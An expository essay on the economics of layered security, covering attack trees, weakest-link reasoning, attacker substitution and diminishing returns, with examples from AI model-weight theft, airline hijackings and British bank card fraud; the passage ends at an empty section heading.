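# Attacker substitution, weakest links and diminishing returns in layered security spending

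## Attack paths, layers and the cost of theft

In the economics of security, substitution means that an attacker switches to another route or target after the first becomes more expensive. Criminologists call it displacement. An attacker who wants one thing and has several ways to get it will usually take the cheapest, which is the weakest link. Closing that route raises the attacker's cost only to that of the next cheapest, so spending on a single route soon stops improving security.

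Airports, banks and company networks all face this problem. Developers of advanced AI models now face it too, because their most valuable possession is a file that a thief only needs to copy.

### What a thief would be after

A current AI model is a large network of simple computing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the network gives good answers. The trained weights hold more or less everything the model has learned, so whoever copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions.

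Weights are expensive to develop but cheap to use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. Besides the weights and computing power, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be possible to infer from them. A rival firm could sell access to a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost", according to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in a chip's memory.

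States have their own reasons to prevent the theft of model weights. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a theft could erase years of a country's technological lead. Many of a model's safeguards are also built into its weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though RAND had counted at least one leak of a leading model, perhaps two. Without a record of past thefts to draw on, analysts have to estimate the cost of a theft from the costs of its parts.

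A control is any measure a defender uses to make an attack harder, from a hardware login key to a guard at the door. An attack vector is one type of method an attacker can use, such as bribing an employee or exploiting a software flaw; RAND catalogued 38. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel about protecting research know-how, points out that real campaigns usually chain several vectors together. The complete chain, from the first step to the copied file, is an attack path. The cost of theft is what the least costly available path would cost a given attacker in money, time and risk.

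### Attack trees

The usual tool for laying out attack paths is the attack tree. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) draws one for a safe. The attacker's goal, an open safe, is at the top. The next level shows four ways to achieve it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it improperly so that it opens easily later. Each of these breaks down further. For instance, a thief could learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner through threats, a bribe or eavesdropping.

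The tree's branches meet at OR junctions, where any one branch is enough, and AND junctions, where every branch must succeed. For example, an eavesdropper must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. Once the analyst has priced each of the lowest branches, they can calculate the cost of every junction above. An AND junction costs the sum of its branches, and an OR junction costs as much as its cheapest branch.

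Applied to a whole system, this gives the basic rule. If there are n paths, and K₁ to Kₙ stand for their costs, then

cost of theft = min(K₁, K₂, …, Kₙ)

where each K is the sum of the costs of the steps on that path.

Mauw and Oostdijk proved in *Foundations of Attack Trees* that any attack tree can be rewritten as a list of alternative attacks, each a collection of steps, and that the cheapest attack costs the same whether one calculates it from the tree or from the list. Two analysts who group the branches differently will therefore get the same answer if they agree on the steps and their prices. Most of the work is in establishing those steps and prices. Schneier presumed that the prices would come from painstaking research, and he conceded that an analyst may forget an attack.

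Adding up the cheapest way past each barrier can overstate the cost of a break-in when one step defeats several barriers. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) shows this with an office intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then a locked door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, and slipping through the door behind an employee costs $80, for a total of $110. A forged badge costs $100 and works at either point. If the same badge opens both, the whole break-in costs $100, because the intruder pays for each distinct step once, however many barriers it opens. The error here is only $10, but it could be far larger in a company where one administrator's password opens five systems that look like separate obstacles.

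### Layers and paths

A layer is a control that an attacker on a given path must defeat in addition to the others on that path. In the rule above, it adds a term to that path's sum, so the path's cost rises or stays the same. A new path adds another sum to the list from which the attacker picks the minimum, so the cost of theft can only fall or stay the same.

As an invented example, suppose a company keeps the weights on a server in a guarded room. Getting past the guard costs a thief $50,000 and breaking the server's lock costs another $30,000, so theft costs $80,000. The company adds an alarm that costs $20,000 to defeat, which raises the total to $100,000. Then an engineer copies the weights for a test onto an office machine that a thief can reach for $15,000. Theft now costs $15,000, and adding more alarms to the guarded room will not raise that figure.

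That office machine fits an entry in RAND's catalogue, which lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to bypass the primary security system altogether. Security engineers often speak of "defence in depth", meaning several layers of controls, so that some still hold if others fail. This is sound advice for protecting a given path, but an organisation can have layered security and still leave another path with no layers at all. RAND similarly concluded from its catalogue that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others.

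Even careful technical work on protecting weights tends to address one attack path at a time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who already controls the server running the model and wants to send the weights to an accomplice outside. The defender has some advantages here, because weights are very large and a language model's normal traffic is mostly text, which makes it predictable. But the paper excludes timing channels (leaks through the timing of a system's operations), uploads through a developer's laptop, and theft of the hardware. That is a fair way to define a research question, but a company that installed only this defence would not make theft through a developer's laptop any more expensive.

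Schneier illustrated this with PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Users in the 1990s worried about whether to use a 1,024-bit or a 2,048-bit key, but an attacker could record their keystrokes or tamper with the program on their hard drive for much less than it would cost to break either key. He compared choosing the longer key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy would run straight into it.

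An attack the analyst forgets has the same effect as the copy the engineer forgot. If the prices are right, leaving a path off the attack tree can make the calculated cost of theft too high but never too low, so any error makes the system look safer than it is.

### What the defender pays and what it buys

Schneier also used his tree to test a countermeasure. The cheapest attack on the safe that needed no special equipment was to bribe someone who knew the combination, for $20,000. If the employer paid that person more, so that the bribe had to be $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise to only $60,000, because the thief could hire thugs to threaten somebody for that amount instead.

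The price of the bribe rose by $60,000 and the cost of opening the safe by $40,000, so each dollar added to the bribe raised the cost of opening the safe by about 67 cents on average. This average is misleading because the first $40,000 counted in full, up to the point where the bribe cost as much as the thugs, and the last $20,000 added nothing. Any further increase in the bribe would also add nothing. A decision about whether to spend more should depend on the marginal return, which is the gain from the next dollar, rather than the total return on all the dollars so far. An employer looking only at the total would see that the safe had become three times as expensive to open, and might well conclude that pay rises work and grant another one.

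These figures are all costs to the attacker. Schneier doesn't say what the pay rise cost the employer. Either side's cost can be much larger than the other's. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, and keeping such cables out of a large company would cost much more than that. A measure of the return on security spending has to relate the two costs, as the increase in the cost of theft for each dollar the defender spends.

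Mauw and Oostdijk consider a defender who wants to block every attack. Blocking one step is enough to block a path, so the defender picks the cheapest step to block on each path and adds up these costs across all paths. The attacker instead adds up the cost of the steps along each path and picks the path with the lowest total.

However, this sum can overstate the defender's cost. In another of their examples, a burglar can steal the key, force the lock or pick the lock, but has to open the door in every case. If barring the door is the cheapest way to block each path, a sum over the paths counts the cost of three bars, although one bar would block all three paths. A measure like this, which raises the cost of many paths at once, is a shared control.

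### Whose cost?

The cost of an attack path depends on the attacker. Schneier observed that bored graduate students will rarely resort to bribery or blackmail, whereas organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and will risk prison. The cheapest path through the same attack tree can therefore differ between the two groups.

RAND sorts attackers into five tiers of operational capacity (OC), each with a matching security level meant to stop it. OC1 is roughly one person with some expertise, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. It also includes insiders, who have less money and skill but already have access. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. OC5 involves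 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, which only the most capable states would commit, and only to a handful of top priorities.

Prices are especially unreliable at the upper end. An analyst might estimate that a way to take over a computer through its Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, and enter that figure in the attack tree. But a state agency that built such a tool last year and can use it many times pays far less for one more attack, a problem RAND warns about. Market prices in the tree will therefore overstate what theft costs the best-equipped attackers.

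### Four paths and $20 million

Schneier's patent on attack trees, filed in December 1996, lists allocating a security budget as one of their uses. A small example shows what that involves.

Suppose a thief can reach a developer's weights by four paths, A, B, C and D, which would cost one particular attacker $1 million, $3 million, $6 million and $10 million. These numbers are invented. The example also assumes that each dollar spent hardening a path adds exactly one dollar to the cost of attacking it, which isn't true of any real control. The paths share no steps, so hardening one doesn't affect the other three. Both the developer and the attacker know all four costs, and the attacker wants only the weights.

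Theft currently costs $1 million, the price of path A. On budget alone, an OC3 operation could barely afford path A and no other path, while an OC4 operation could afford any of the four. The developer now has $20 million for hardening, equal to the combined cost of the four paths, and must decide where to spend it.

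## When the weakest link decides, and when it does not

Path A is the obvious place for the developer to start, because a thief who can get the weights for $1 million has no reason to pay $3 million. This is the reasoning behind the security proverb that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. The argument depends on five premises.

1. Any one path is enough to get the attacker what they want.
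2. The attacker can find the cheapest path.
3. The attacker can use that path as readily as any other.
4. The attacker keeps trying against this one target until they succeed or run out of paths.
5. The defender cannot undo a success.

If all five conditions hold, theft costs the attacker only as much as the cheapest path, and spending to defend the other paths adds no protection while that path stays as it is. For most potential victims of computer crime, at least one of the conditions does not hold.

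### Blocking 99 attacks out of 100

The idea of an attacker who never gives up has drawn the most thorough criticism. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* starts from the usual textbook picture, in which Alice owns something, Mallory wants it, and Mallory has a list of possible attacks. Blocking every attack on the list is enough to keep Alice safe, and it is also necessary if Mallory is determined enough to try them all.

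Herley disputes that blocking every attack is "necessary". If it were, a user who blocked 99 attacks out of 100 would be no better off than one who blocked none, and almost every security measure would have a marginal benefit of zero. Users could not make trade-offs either, such as deciding whether keylogging software is a bigger danger than a stranger looking over their shoulder, because they would have to stop both. And since nobody can list every attack, including those not yet invented, everyone's position would be hopeless.

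Experience contradicts this. When Herley wrote, about two billion people used the internet, and most of them ignored most security precautions without being regularly harmed. There were also too few attackers for every user to face a determined one. Even two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, would have had a thousand users each.

Herley expects the objection that nobody takes the textbook picture so literally. People who teach it usually add that protection should be proportional to the value of what is protected. He finds this too vague to use, because it allows a defender to neglect some attacks but does not specify which.

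The textbook weakest-link model falls short partly because it ignores what each path costs the attacker. Blocking 99 paths out of 100 is worth a great deal if the last one is expensive to attack. But costs alone don't explain why so many people with cheap, open paths come to no harm. To explain that, Herley considers whether the attacker makes a profit.

A criminal who works for money needs the average gain from an attack to exceed its average cost. Those averages must include failed attacks, and the cost must include finding victims and turning access into cash. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. The password is a very weak link, since anyone who knows that name can open the account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than a criminal would gain from the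 few accounts those names opened.

They conclude that an attacker who targets a whole population faces the sum of its members' efforts. One careless user doesn't give the attacker everyone else's money, and each user who resists lowers the attacker's average return. An imperfect precaution therefore does some good, whereas in the textbook weakest-link model it does none.

This constraint does not apply to attacks that cost hardly any more to run against two million people than against one million. Mass e-mail fraud is the standard example, and Herley thinks everyone has to defend against it. But such attacks are a minority, and they are hard to hide. It is more reasonable to neglect an attack that takes separate work for each victim, especially if the attacker can't tell which victims would be worth the work.

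### Finding the victims worth attacking

Herley works out how hard it is to choose victims when good ones are rare. Suppose that one person in 100 is worth attacking, or 10,000 in a population of one million. Suppose also that the attacker knows some outward signs, such as occupation and postcode, and that 90% of the people who show them are worth attacking. If all 10,000 show the signs, then about 1,100 of the other 990,000 people must show them too.

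Suppose the attacker uses the same signs for a different fraud, for which only one person in 100,000 is worth attacking. The million people then include only ten good victims. All ten show the signs, but so do about 1,100 others, so the chance that a person who shows them is worth attacking falls from 90% to about 0.9%.

Herley's own figure is 0.09%, because he treats the chance as strictly proportional to the density of good victims. That approximation is inaccurate when the chance starts as high as 90%, but his conclusion still holds after the correction. An attacker who needs one success in 20 would do very well from the first fraud and lose money on the second, with the same skill and the same signs.

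As a rule of thumb, if an attacker needs a fraction T of attacks to succeed and a fraction d of the population is worth attacking, the signs used to pick targets have to be about T/d times as common among good victims as among everyone else. If one attack in 20 has to succeed and one person in 10,000 is a good victim, that is 500 times. Herley compares this with mammograms, which flag about 94% of cancers and about 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of only 14.5 after decades of medical research. A criminal starts with much less information, and has to find some victims before learning which signs identify them.

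Attackers can succeed more often by attacking only the most promising targets, but then they miss nearly everyone else. In one of Herley's illustrations, one person in 100,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in ten to succeed. Less than 1% of the people worth attacking are then recognisable enough to attack at a profit, so the rest are safe however poor their security.

### Attackers who avoid work

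Attackers who do have a target don't use every weakness in it. To break in through a software flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a program that takes advantage of that flaw, and exploits take time and skill to write. Allodi and Massacci, in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, reasoned that someone attacking computers in bulk will write a new exploit only if it brings in enough extra revenue to cover its cost. If an existing exploit already works on most copies of a program, a second would add little revenue, so the attacker will keep using the old one until enough people have updated their software.

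They tested this on records that the security company Symantec collected from more than a million machines between July 2009 and July 2012. For each pair of successive attacks on a machine, they checked whether the second used the same flaw as the first. One flaw accounted for the great majority of attacks on any given version of a program. A machine became more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than on the old one only after about 800 days.

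One exception was version 7 of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser at the time. Attackers used two of its flaws, but the second exploit was little more than a rearranged copy of the first and so took almost no effort to write. Results for server software were also mixed. New exploits for it appeared after a median of 117 days, compared with 454 for browser plug-ins. Allodi and Massacci had expected servers to be different, because companies maintain them better and put other defences around them.

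Allodi, Massacci and Williams later developed the theory in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2021) and tested it on two million attack signatures. They estimated that attackers were using about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in the public databases against web users.

These findings count against the premise that an attacker can use every path equally easily. The cheapest path still sets the cost of theft, but which path is cheapest depends on the attacker. Fixing the one flaw that criminals are using is worth more than fixing ten for which nobody has written an exploit. This may be less true now than in 2012. If AI tools make exploits cheap to write, the Internet Explorer case suggests that attackers will use more of them.

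Attackers also have to find the cheapest path before they can take it. A thief who has discovered only paths B and D will spend $3 million to steal the developer's weights, although path A would have cost $1 million. A real theft may therefore cost more than the minimum. A developer would be unwise to count on the difference, since the thief could learn of path A at any time.

### Alarms, refunds and blacklists

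In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman argues that the weakest-link proverb is wrong because nobody builds a properly designed system as a chain. An aeroplane keeps flying when one engine fails. A burglar who breaks a window lock still has to deal with the alarm, and a hacker who gets through a company's firewall still has to get past the software that monitors the network. Hoepman instead compares security to a wall that people shoot at. Sometimes one hole is big enough to crawl through, but usually it takes several.

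This is a fair objection to how people often use the proverb, since getting past a building's weakest lock may not lead an attacker anywhere useful. It doesn't refute the premise that any one path suffices, because the lock and the alarm are two layers on the same path.

Another of Hoepman's examples undermines a different premise, that a defender cannot undo an attacker's success. Suppose a criminal breaks the protection on a smart card that holds electronic money and raises its balance. The card's operator records every payment, so its software can detect that the card has spent more than it ever held. The operator then blacklists the card's number and shops' card readers refuse it, so the successful attack pays only for a short time.

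Banks have a similar advantage. Herley points out that they can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. A thief with a stolen password therefore needs a "money mule", someone who receives the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible method such as Western Union. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before the bank notices. The supply of mules limits this kind of theft much more than the supply of passwords does, which would explain reports that stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

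When someone steals model weights, an alarm can help while the thief is still inside or while the very large file is being copied out. After that, the developer cannot reverse the theft as a bank can reverse a transfer, or block the copy as a card reader can refuse a copied card. The thief keeps the file even if the developer goes to court or trains a better model.

### Paths that run through other firms

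So far we have assumed that one developer controls every path. In practice an AI lab relies on other companies, such as a cloud provider that runs its computers or a contractor that maintains them, and the security of those companies depends on how much they choose to spend on it.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which a group's efforts can combine, and *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, applied them to computer systems. Varian illustrates them with a city's defences. In the total effort case, the strength of a wall depends on how much work all the builders put in together. In the weakest link case, the enemy will climb over at the lowest point, so the city's safety depends on whoever builds the lowest stretch. In the best shot case, there are several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters.

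In Varian's model, the chance P(X) that the system holds rises with the level of security X, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. Party i gains vᵢ if the system holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of its own effort xᵢ, so its expected payoff is

P(X)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Each party wants more security until its own benefit from one more unit equals the cost, that is, when vᵢP′(X) = cᵢ. Parties with more to lose and lower costs therefore want more security.

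As an invented example, suppose that if each had to provide security alone, the lab would want 10 units, the cloud provider 4, and a small maintenance contractor 1. Varian's results then give the following levels.

| How efforts combine | Security level X | Who sets the level | Outcome in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost | 10, all from the lab; the others free-ride |
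| Weakest link | min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | the party with the lowest ratio | 1, from each of the three |
| Best shot | max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | the party with the highest ratio | 10, all from the lab; the others free-ride |

A lab will meet all three cases. When companies pool their sightings of the same hacking group, their efforts add up. When they all use the same program and one of them finds and reports a flaw in it, the best effort protects everybody. But if all three companies can reach the weights, the lab is in the weakest-link case. It would pay for 10 units, but every unit above the contractor's one is wasted.

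One unit is the best outcome the three can expect, but zero is also stable, because if each believes the others will do nothing, none of them gains by doing anything.

Hirshleifer showed that groups fall less far short of what would be best for them in the weakest-link case than in the total-effort case, and further short in the best-shot case. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in experiments. This makes sense because a party that slacks on the weakest link lowers its own security along with everyone else's. But that incentive doesn't help the lab, because its contractor isn't free-riding and the level is still 1.

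Adding suppliers makes this worse. Varian found that when the parties' costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more of them join, because a newcomer may be the one who finds security most expensive. For the lab, each additional contractor with access to the weights gives attackers another path to them. A system that depends on total effort becomes more reliable as parties join, because a newcomer may be able to provide security more cheaply than anyone before.

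Varian also found that, in the weakest-link case, making a party legally liable for the others' losses whenever the system fails is generally not enough. He recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only a party that falls short of it has to pay. No party gains by dropping below the standard if everyone else meets it, and because the standard is published, each party knows what to expect of the others.

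A lab can write such a standard into its contracts, but the threat of damages is limited because a small contractor could never pay for the loss of the weights. The lab may do better to pay for the contractor's security itself, or to take away the contractor's access.

*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) points out that a link between two computers is only as secure as the less secure of the two. Two contractors with access to the same lab's model weights are weak links in this sense, because a thief can get the weights through whichever contractor is less secure. *Secure or Insure?*, by the same three researchers, describes a related case called the weakest target, in which the attacker harms only the least protected party. Two rival labs are in this position if a thief would be happy with either lab's model, and the better-protected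 lab escapes. The researchers found that parties in the weakest-target case nearly always spend more than would be best for the group, because each tries to stay slightly better protected than the least protected party.

### A compulsory minimum

*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) tests a minimum standard in a simulation of ransomware, in which attackers disable a company's files and demand payment. The simulation has 5,000 defenders, 50 attackers and 200 insurers. The defenders' wealth is distributed like the revenue of the world's 1,000 largest companies, and the attackers are on average a thousandth as rich.

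Before the attacks begin, each defender chooses to invest in security, buy insurance or do nothing, whichever gives the lowest expected loss. A defender's security is the probability that it will stop an attack. Spending 1% of its wealth each round, roughly the real-world average, gives a defender a 28% chance of stopping an attack, and further spending brings diminishing gains. In every round, each attacker picks 100 defenders at random and attacks if it expects to make a profit and can afford the cost.

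When the defenders chose for themselves, they lost everything in all 100 runs. Most did nothing in most rounds, average security fell almost to zero, and the attackers grew rich on ransoms. By the time security began to improve, the attackers could afford to attack anyone.

A compulsory minimum of 1% also ended in ruin, although the defenders spent most of their money on security. With a minimum of 2%, average security passed 70% within about ten rounds, while the attackers were still poor. They could not afford to attack, so the attacks stopped. The defenders kept a sizeable part of their wealth and spent less on security overall than they had with the 1% minimum. Minimums of 3% to 5% also stopped the attacks, but the defenders spent somewhat more than they needed to.

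Hastings and Sethumadhavan describe their defenders as perfect players, but each defender minimises only its expected loss for the coming round, using a rough estimate of how common attacks are. No defender considers that a ransom it pays today will finance an attack later. More farsighted defenders might do better, although each would still depend on the others.

The 2% figure also depends on a closed economy in which nobody earns anything. When the defenders' wealth grew by 1% or more each round, they outgrew their losses with almost no security. The researchers declined to draw strong conclusions from that version, but its result is a good reason not to treat 2% as a target for real companies.

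Weak defenders determined what happened to strong ones in the simulation, even though it had no weakest-link rule built in. They did so by providing attackers with money rather than access to the strong defenders' systems. A state intelligence agency isn't funded by ransoms, so a rule that cut off ransomware gangs' income would not reduce its budget. The case for setting a minimum security standard for an AI lab's suppliers therefore has to rest on the suppliers' access to the model weights.

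### A gang and a government

The weakest-link argument fits an ordinary fraud or ransomware gang poorly. The gang needs only one path into a company, but it has no special reason to persist with that company. It prefers the tools it already has, and a bank may recover what the gang steals. A measure that increases the gang's work per victim is therefore worth having, even if it leaves other paths open.

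A gang that set out to steal model weights would be more dangerous. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argued that attacks on chosen individuals are profitable only when a few of them hold most of the value and the attacker can see who they are. A handful of famous companies, each with an extremely valuable file, fits that description, so the gang could easily choose a victim. It would still need a buyer, and would have no reason to continue once the expected cost of the attack exceeded what the buyer would pay.

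A state that wants a particular lab's weights has neither problem, because it knows its target and can use the weights itself. RAND's top tier of attacker is about as close to the textbook Mallory as any real attacker is likely to be. The theft also can't be undone once the state has a copy.

Critics of the weakest-link model mostly exempt this case. Herley's abstract for *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* calls the textbook model "appropriate in high-assurance settings". Allodi and Massacci set aside attackers dedicated to one target, partly because there is little or no data on them. The exemption is reasonable, but it leaves the argument least tested where it matters most for model weights.

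When the attacker is a state, the doubtful premises are that it finds the cheapest path and that it uses it. Allodi and colleagues say the most specialised groups have the resources to study a target closely, find flaws that nobody else knows about and tailor the whole attack to that target. Even so, a state can't see everything inside a lab, and each failed attempt may alert the lab to a path it had overlooked. The state may also have good hackers but few spies, or be unwilling to send burglars into a friendly country. All this could raise the real cost of an attack above the minimum, by an amount the lab has no good way to measure.

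Varian's paper briefly models a contest between one defender and one attacker, in which the chance of a break-in depends on the difference between their efforts. The side whose costs are lower in proportion to its stake wins. A defender with this advantage makes just enough effort to keep the attacker away, and the attacker gives up. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps trying. Varian assumes that each extra unit of effort costs the same up to a fixed ceiling, which makes the outcome more clear-cut than in real contests. A gang's stake is what it can sell the weights for, while a state's may be years of technological advantage, so a lab could be strong enough to make the gang give up and still need its maximum effort against the state.

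## Do attackers switch when a path is closed?

When a lab hardens one path, a gang may give up or move to another path. Either way, it disappears from the hardened path. The lab cannot tell which happened by watching that path alone, but the new control is worth far more if the gang has given up.

When a security control blocks an attack, the attacker can substitute in four ways. They can use another method against the same target, such as bribing an employee instead of hacking a server. They can pick another target, such as a rival lab. They can carry out the same attack somewhere the control doesn't cover. Or they can wait until the guards relax or somebody finds a way around the control. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) describes terrorists changing method, target and country in response to new defences.

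### How much comes back

The displacement rate, D, measures how much of the prevented crime returns in another form:

D = attacks that reappear elsewhere ÷ attacks prevented on the protected path

If a control prevents 100 attacks and 30 reappear elsewhere, the displaced share, D, is 0.3 and the net reduction is 70 attacks. If D is 0, the net reduction is the full 100, and if D is 1, the total number of attacks stays the same. D can also be negative, because attacks sometimes fall in places the control doesn't cover, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

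These counts treat all attacks as equally harmful. If a prevented attack would have done harm h₁ and a displaced one does harm h₂, the benefit for each prevented attack is

h₁ − D × h₂

When displaced attacks are twice as harmful as the original ones, a displacement rate of 50% cancels the control's benefit, and a higher rate increases total harm. Displacement can lead to more harmful attacks in practice. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, terrorists who stopped hijacking aircraft in the 1970s mainly turned to kidnapping, which caused more casualties.

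Even full displacement can leave a defender better off if the new attacks cost the attacker more. Suppose the developer with four paths makes path A too expensive, and the thief moves to path B. The number of attacks hasn't changed, but theft now costs the thief $3 million instead of $1 million.

The rate also depends on whose losses count. If a lab's security drives a thief to a rival lab, the first lab has solved its own problem, but a government that wants to keep both labs' weights out of foreign hands has gained very little.

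Economists call two attack methods substitutes if attackers use the second more when the first becomes more expensive. The methods are complements if attackers use the second less. For example, a company that makes its employees' passwords harder to steal may see fewer break-ins by remote login and fewer fraudulent e-mails from employees' accounts, because both attacks start with a stolen password.

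### Metal detectors and hijackings

The best-known evidence comes from aviation. US airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, after several years of frequent hijackings. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) counted 39 hijackings of flights from US airports in 1969 and two in 1973. They also report an estimate by the economist William Landes that, without compulsory screening and the higher risk of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that took place. Landes noted in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking* that the authorities caught every hijacker in those four years.

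Landes had counted only hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) also examined other attacks, using quarterly figures for transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model predicted each type of attack from the recent history of all types, so it could detect a rise in kidnappings after a fall in hijackings. They added a variable for each of six policies to estimate how much the number of attacks changed after the policy began.

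They found both substitutes and complements among types of attack. After the metal detectors arrived, hijackings fell, and so did incidents involving diplomats. But kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages inside, increased. Stronger defences at US embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run and increased assassinations. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe the same shift as a change of location, with attackers striking less often inside embassy grounds and more often at diplomats outside them.

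Bocchino's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a profile of Enders published by his university, makes a stronger claim. It describes a one-for-one switch from hijacking to other complex operations, such as kidnapping, with no change in the total number of incidents. That would be a displacement rate of 100%.

A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to crime research, reports their averages as about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period. The ratio implies a displacement rate of about 109%. But the net effect on all attacks was not statistically significant, so the true rate could be well below or above 100%. Four of the five studies covered the years 1968 to 1988, and Enders and Sandler worked on three of them, so the five are closer to repeated analyses of one record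 than to independent tests.

Some of the fall in hijackings and some of the rise in kidnappings may also be due to different people, in which case the totals would look like substitution even if nobody had switched. Enders and Sandler's data came from the ITERATE database, which Bandyopadhyay and Sandler say can include a domestic US flight that someone diverts to Cuba to seek asylum. A person who wanted to get to Cuba and could no longer bring a gun on board had little reason to kidnap a diplomat instead.

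### Did terrorists respond at all?

Dugan and colleagues separated terrorists from other hijackers. They collected data on 1,101 hijacking attempts from 1931 to 2003 and analysed the 826 attempts up to 1985 for which they had details of the hijackers and their motives. They used the number of days between attempts to estimate how each policy changed the rate of new attempts.

After February 1973, the rate of non-terrorist hijacking attempts fell by about 63%, and by about 80% for flights from US airports. The rate of terrorist attempts fell by about 47%, which was not statistically significant. Dugan and colleagues concluded that the measures had reduced non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones.

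The data include only 123 terrorist attempts, too few to show that terrorists ignored the metal detectors. The estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 76% to a rise of about 17%. The difference between terrorists and others was not statistically significant, and the researchers call the support for it weak.

Whether hijackings fell matters for Enders and Sandler's result, because only attacks that a control prevents can reappear elsewhere. Substitution is a plausible explanation for the later kidnappings if terrorists cut their hijackings by half, but not if they went on hijacking as often as before.

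It is also hard to tell which measure reduced hijackings. The metal detectors came within about a month of a US agreement with Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers and an order to post police at every passenger checkpoint, so Dugan and colleagues had to treat the three as one policy. They also found a significant fall in hijackings after screening was tightened in January 1972, but the fall was in hijackings of flights from other countries, while the tighter screening applied only to flights from US airports. The timing may have been a coincidence.

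Their study also gives a reason to expect some diffusion of benefits, because hijackings became more frequent after a run of successful ones. They cite Holden's earlier finding that each successful hijacking for transport in the United States led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, and each successful hijacking for ransom led to two. A control that stops one hijacking from succeeding may therefore also prevent some attempts to imitate it.

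The benefit didn't last indefinitely. Around 1980, hijackers who wanted to reach Cuba threatened crews with bottles of liquid they claimed was flammable, which metal detectors could not pick up. Others used plastic guns. An evaluation that ended in 1976 would not have included either tactic.

Enders concludes in Bocchino's profile that governments should go after terrorists' money, weapons and recruits, since that hinders every kind of attack. This is a shared control in the terms used here. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler caution that offensive measures can provoke more attacks, as the US air raid on Libya did for a few months in 1986.

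### British bank cards

Payment fraud gives better evidence, because banks count their losses every year and can often see how a criminal used a card. Older cards stored their details on a magnetic stripe that was easy to copy, and shops checked a signature. From 2004, British banks introduced "chip and PIN" cards, which have a chip that is much harder to copy and require the customer to enter a secret number.

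Fraud in British shops fell quickly. APACS, the UK payments association at the time, put losses on face-to-face transactions at £218.8 million in 2004 and £73 million in 2007. Electronic Payments International published the losses for the main types of card fraud, in millions of pounds:

| Year | Card not present (internet, phone and mail order) | Counterfeit cards | Lost or stolen cards |
|---|---|---|---|
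| 2004 | 150.8 | 129.7 | 114.4 |
| 2005 | 183.2 | 96.8 | 89.0 |
| 2006 | 212.7 | 98.6 | 68.5 |
| 2007 | 290.5 | 144.3 | 56.2 |
| 2008 | 328.4 | 169.8 | 54.1 |

Losses on lost and stolen cards fell every year, as you would expect if a thief needs the PIN as well as the card. Card-not-present fraud, which chips don't prevent, more than doubled.

Card counterfeiting fell at first and then rose above its old level. British cards still had a magnetic stripe so that they would work abroad, and criminals copied it. *UK banking fraud losses rise to £301.7m* (Leyden) describes criminals using the copies, with stolen PINs, in overseas machines that read only the stripe. Fraud abroad came to £121.2 million in the first half of 2008, about 40% of all card fraud losses.

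This is unusually direct evidence of substitution. Criminals were taking money from the same British accounts, with copies of the same kind of card, in countries where the new control didn't work, whereas rising kidnappings and falling hijackings might involve different groups. Böhme and Moore (2010), who later built a model of security spending around cases like this, say the banks had correctly predicted the fall in fraud on lost and stolen cards in Britain but had not foreseen how quickly criminals would change tactics.

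### Putting a number on it

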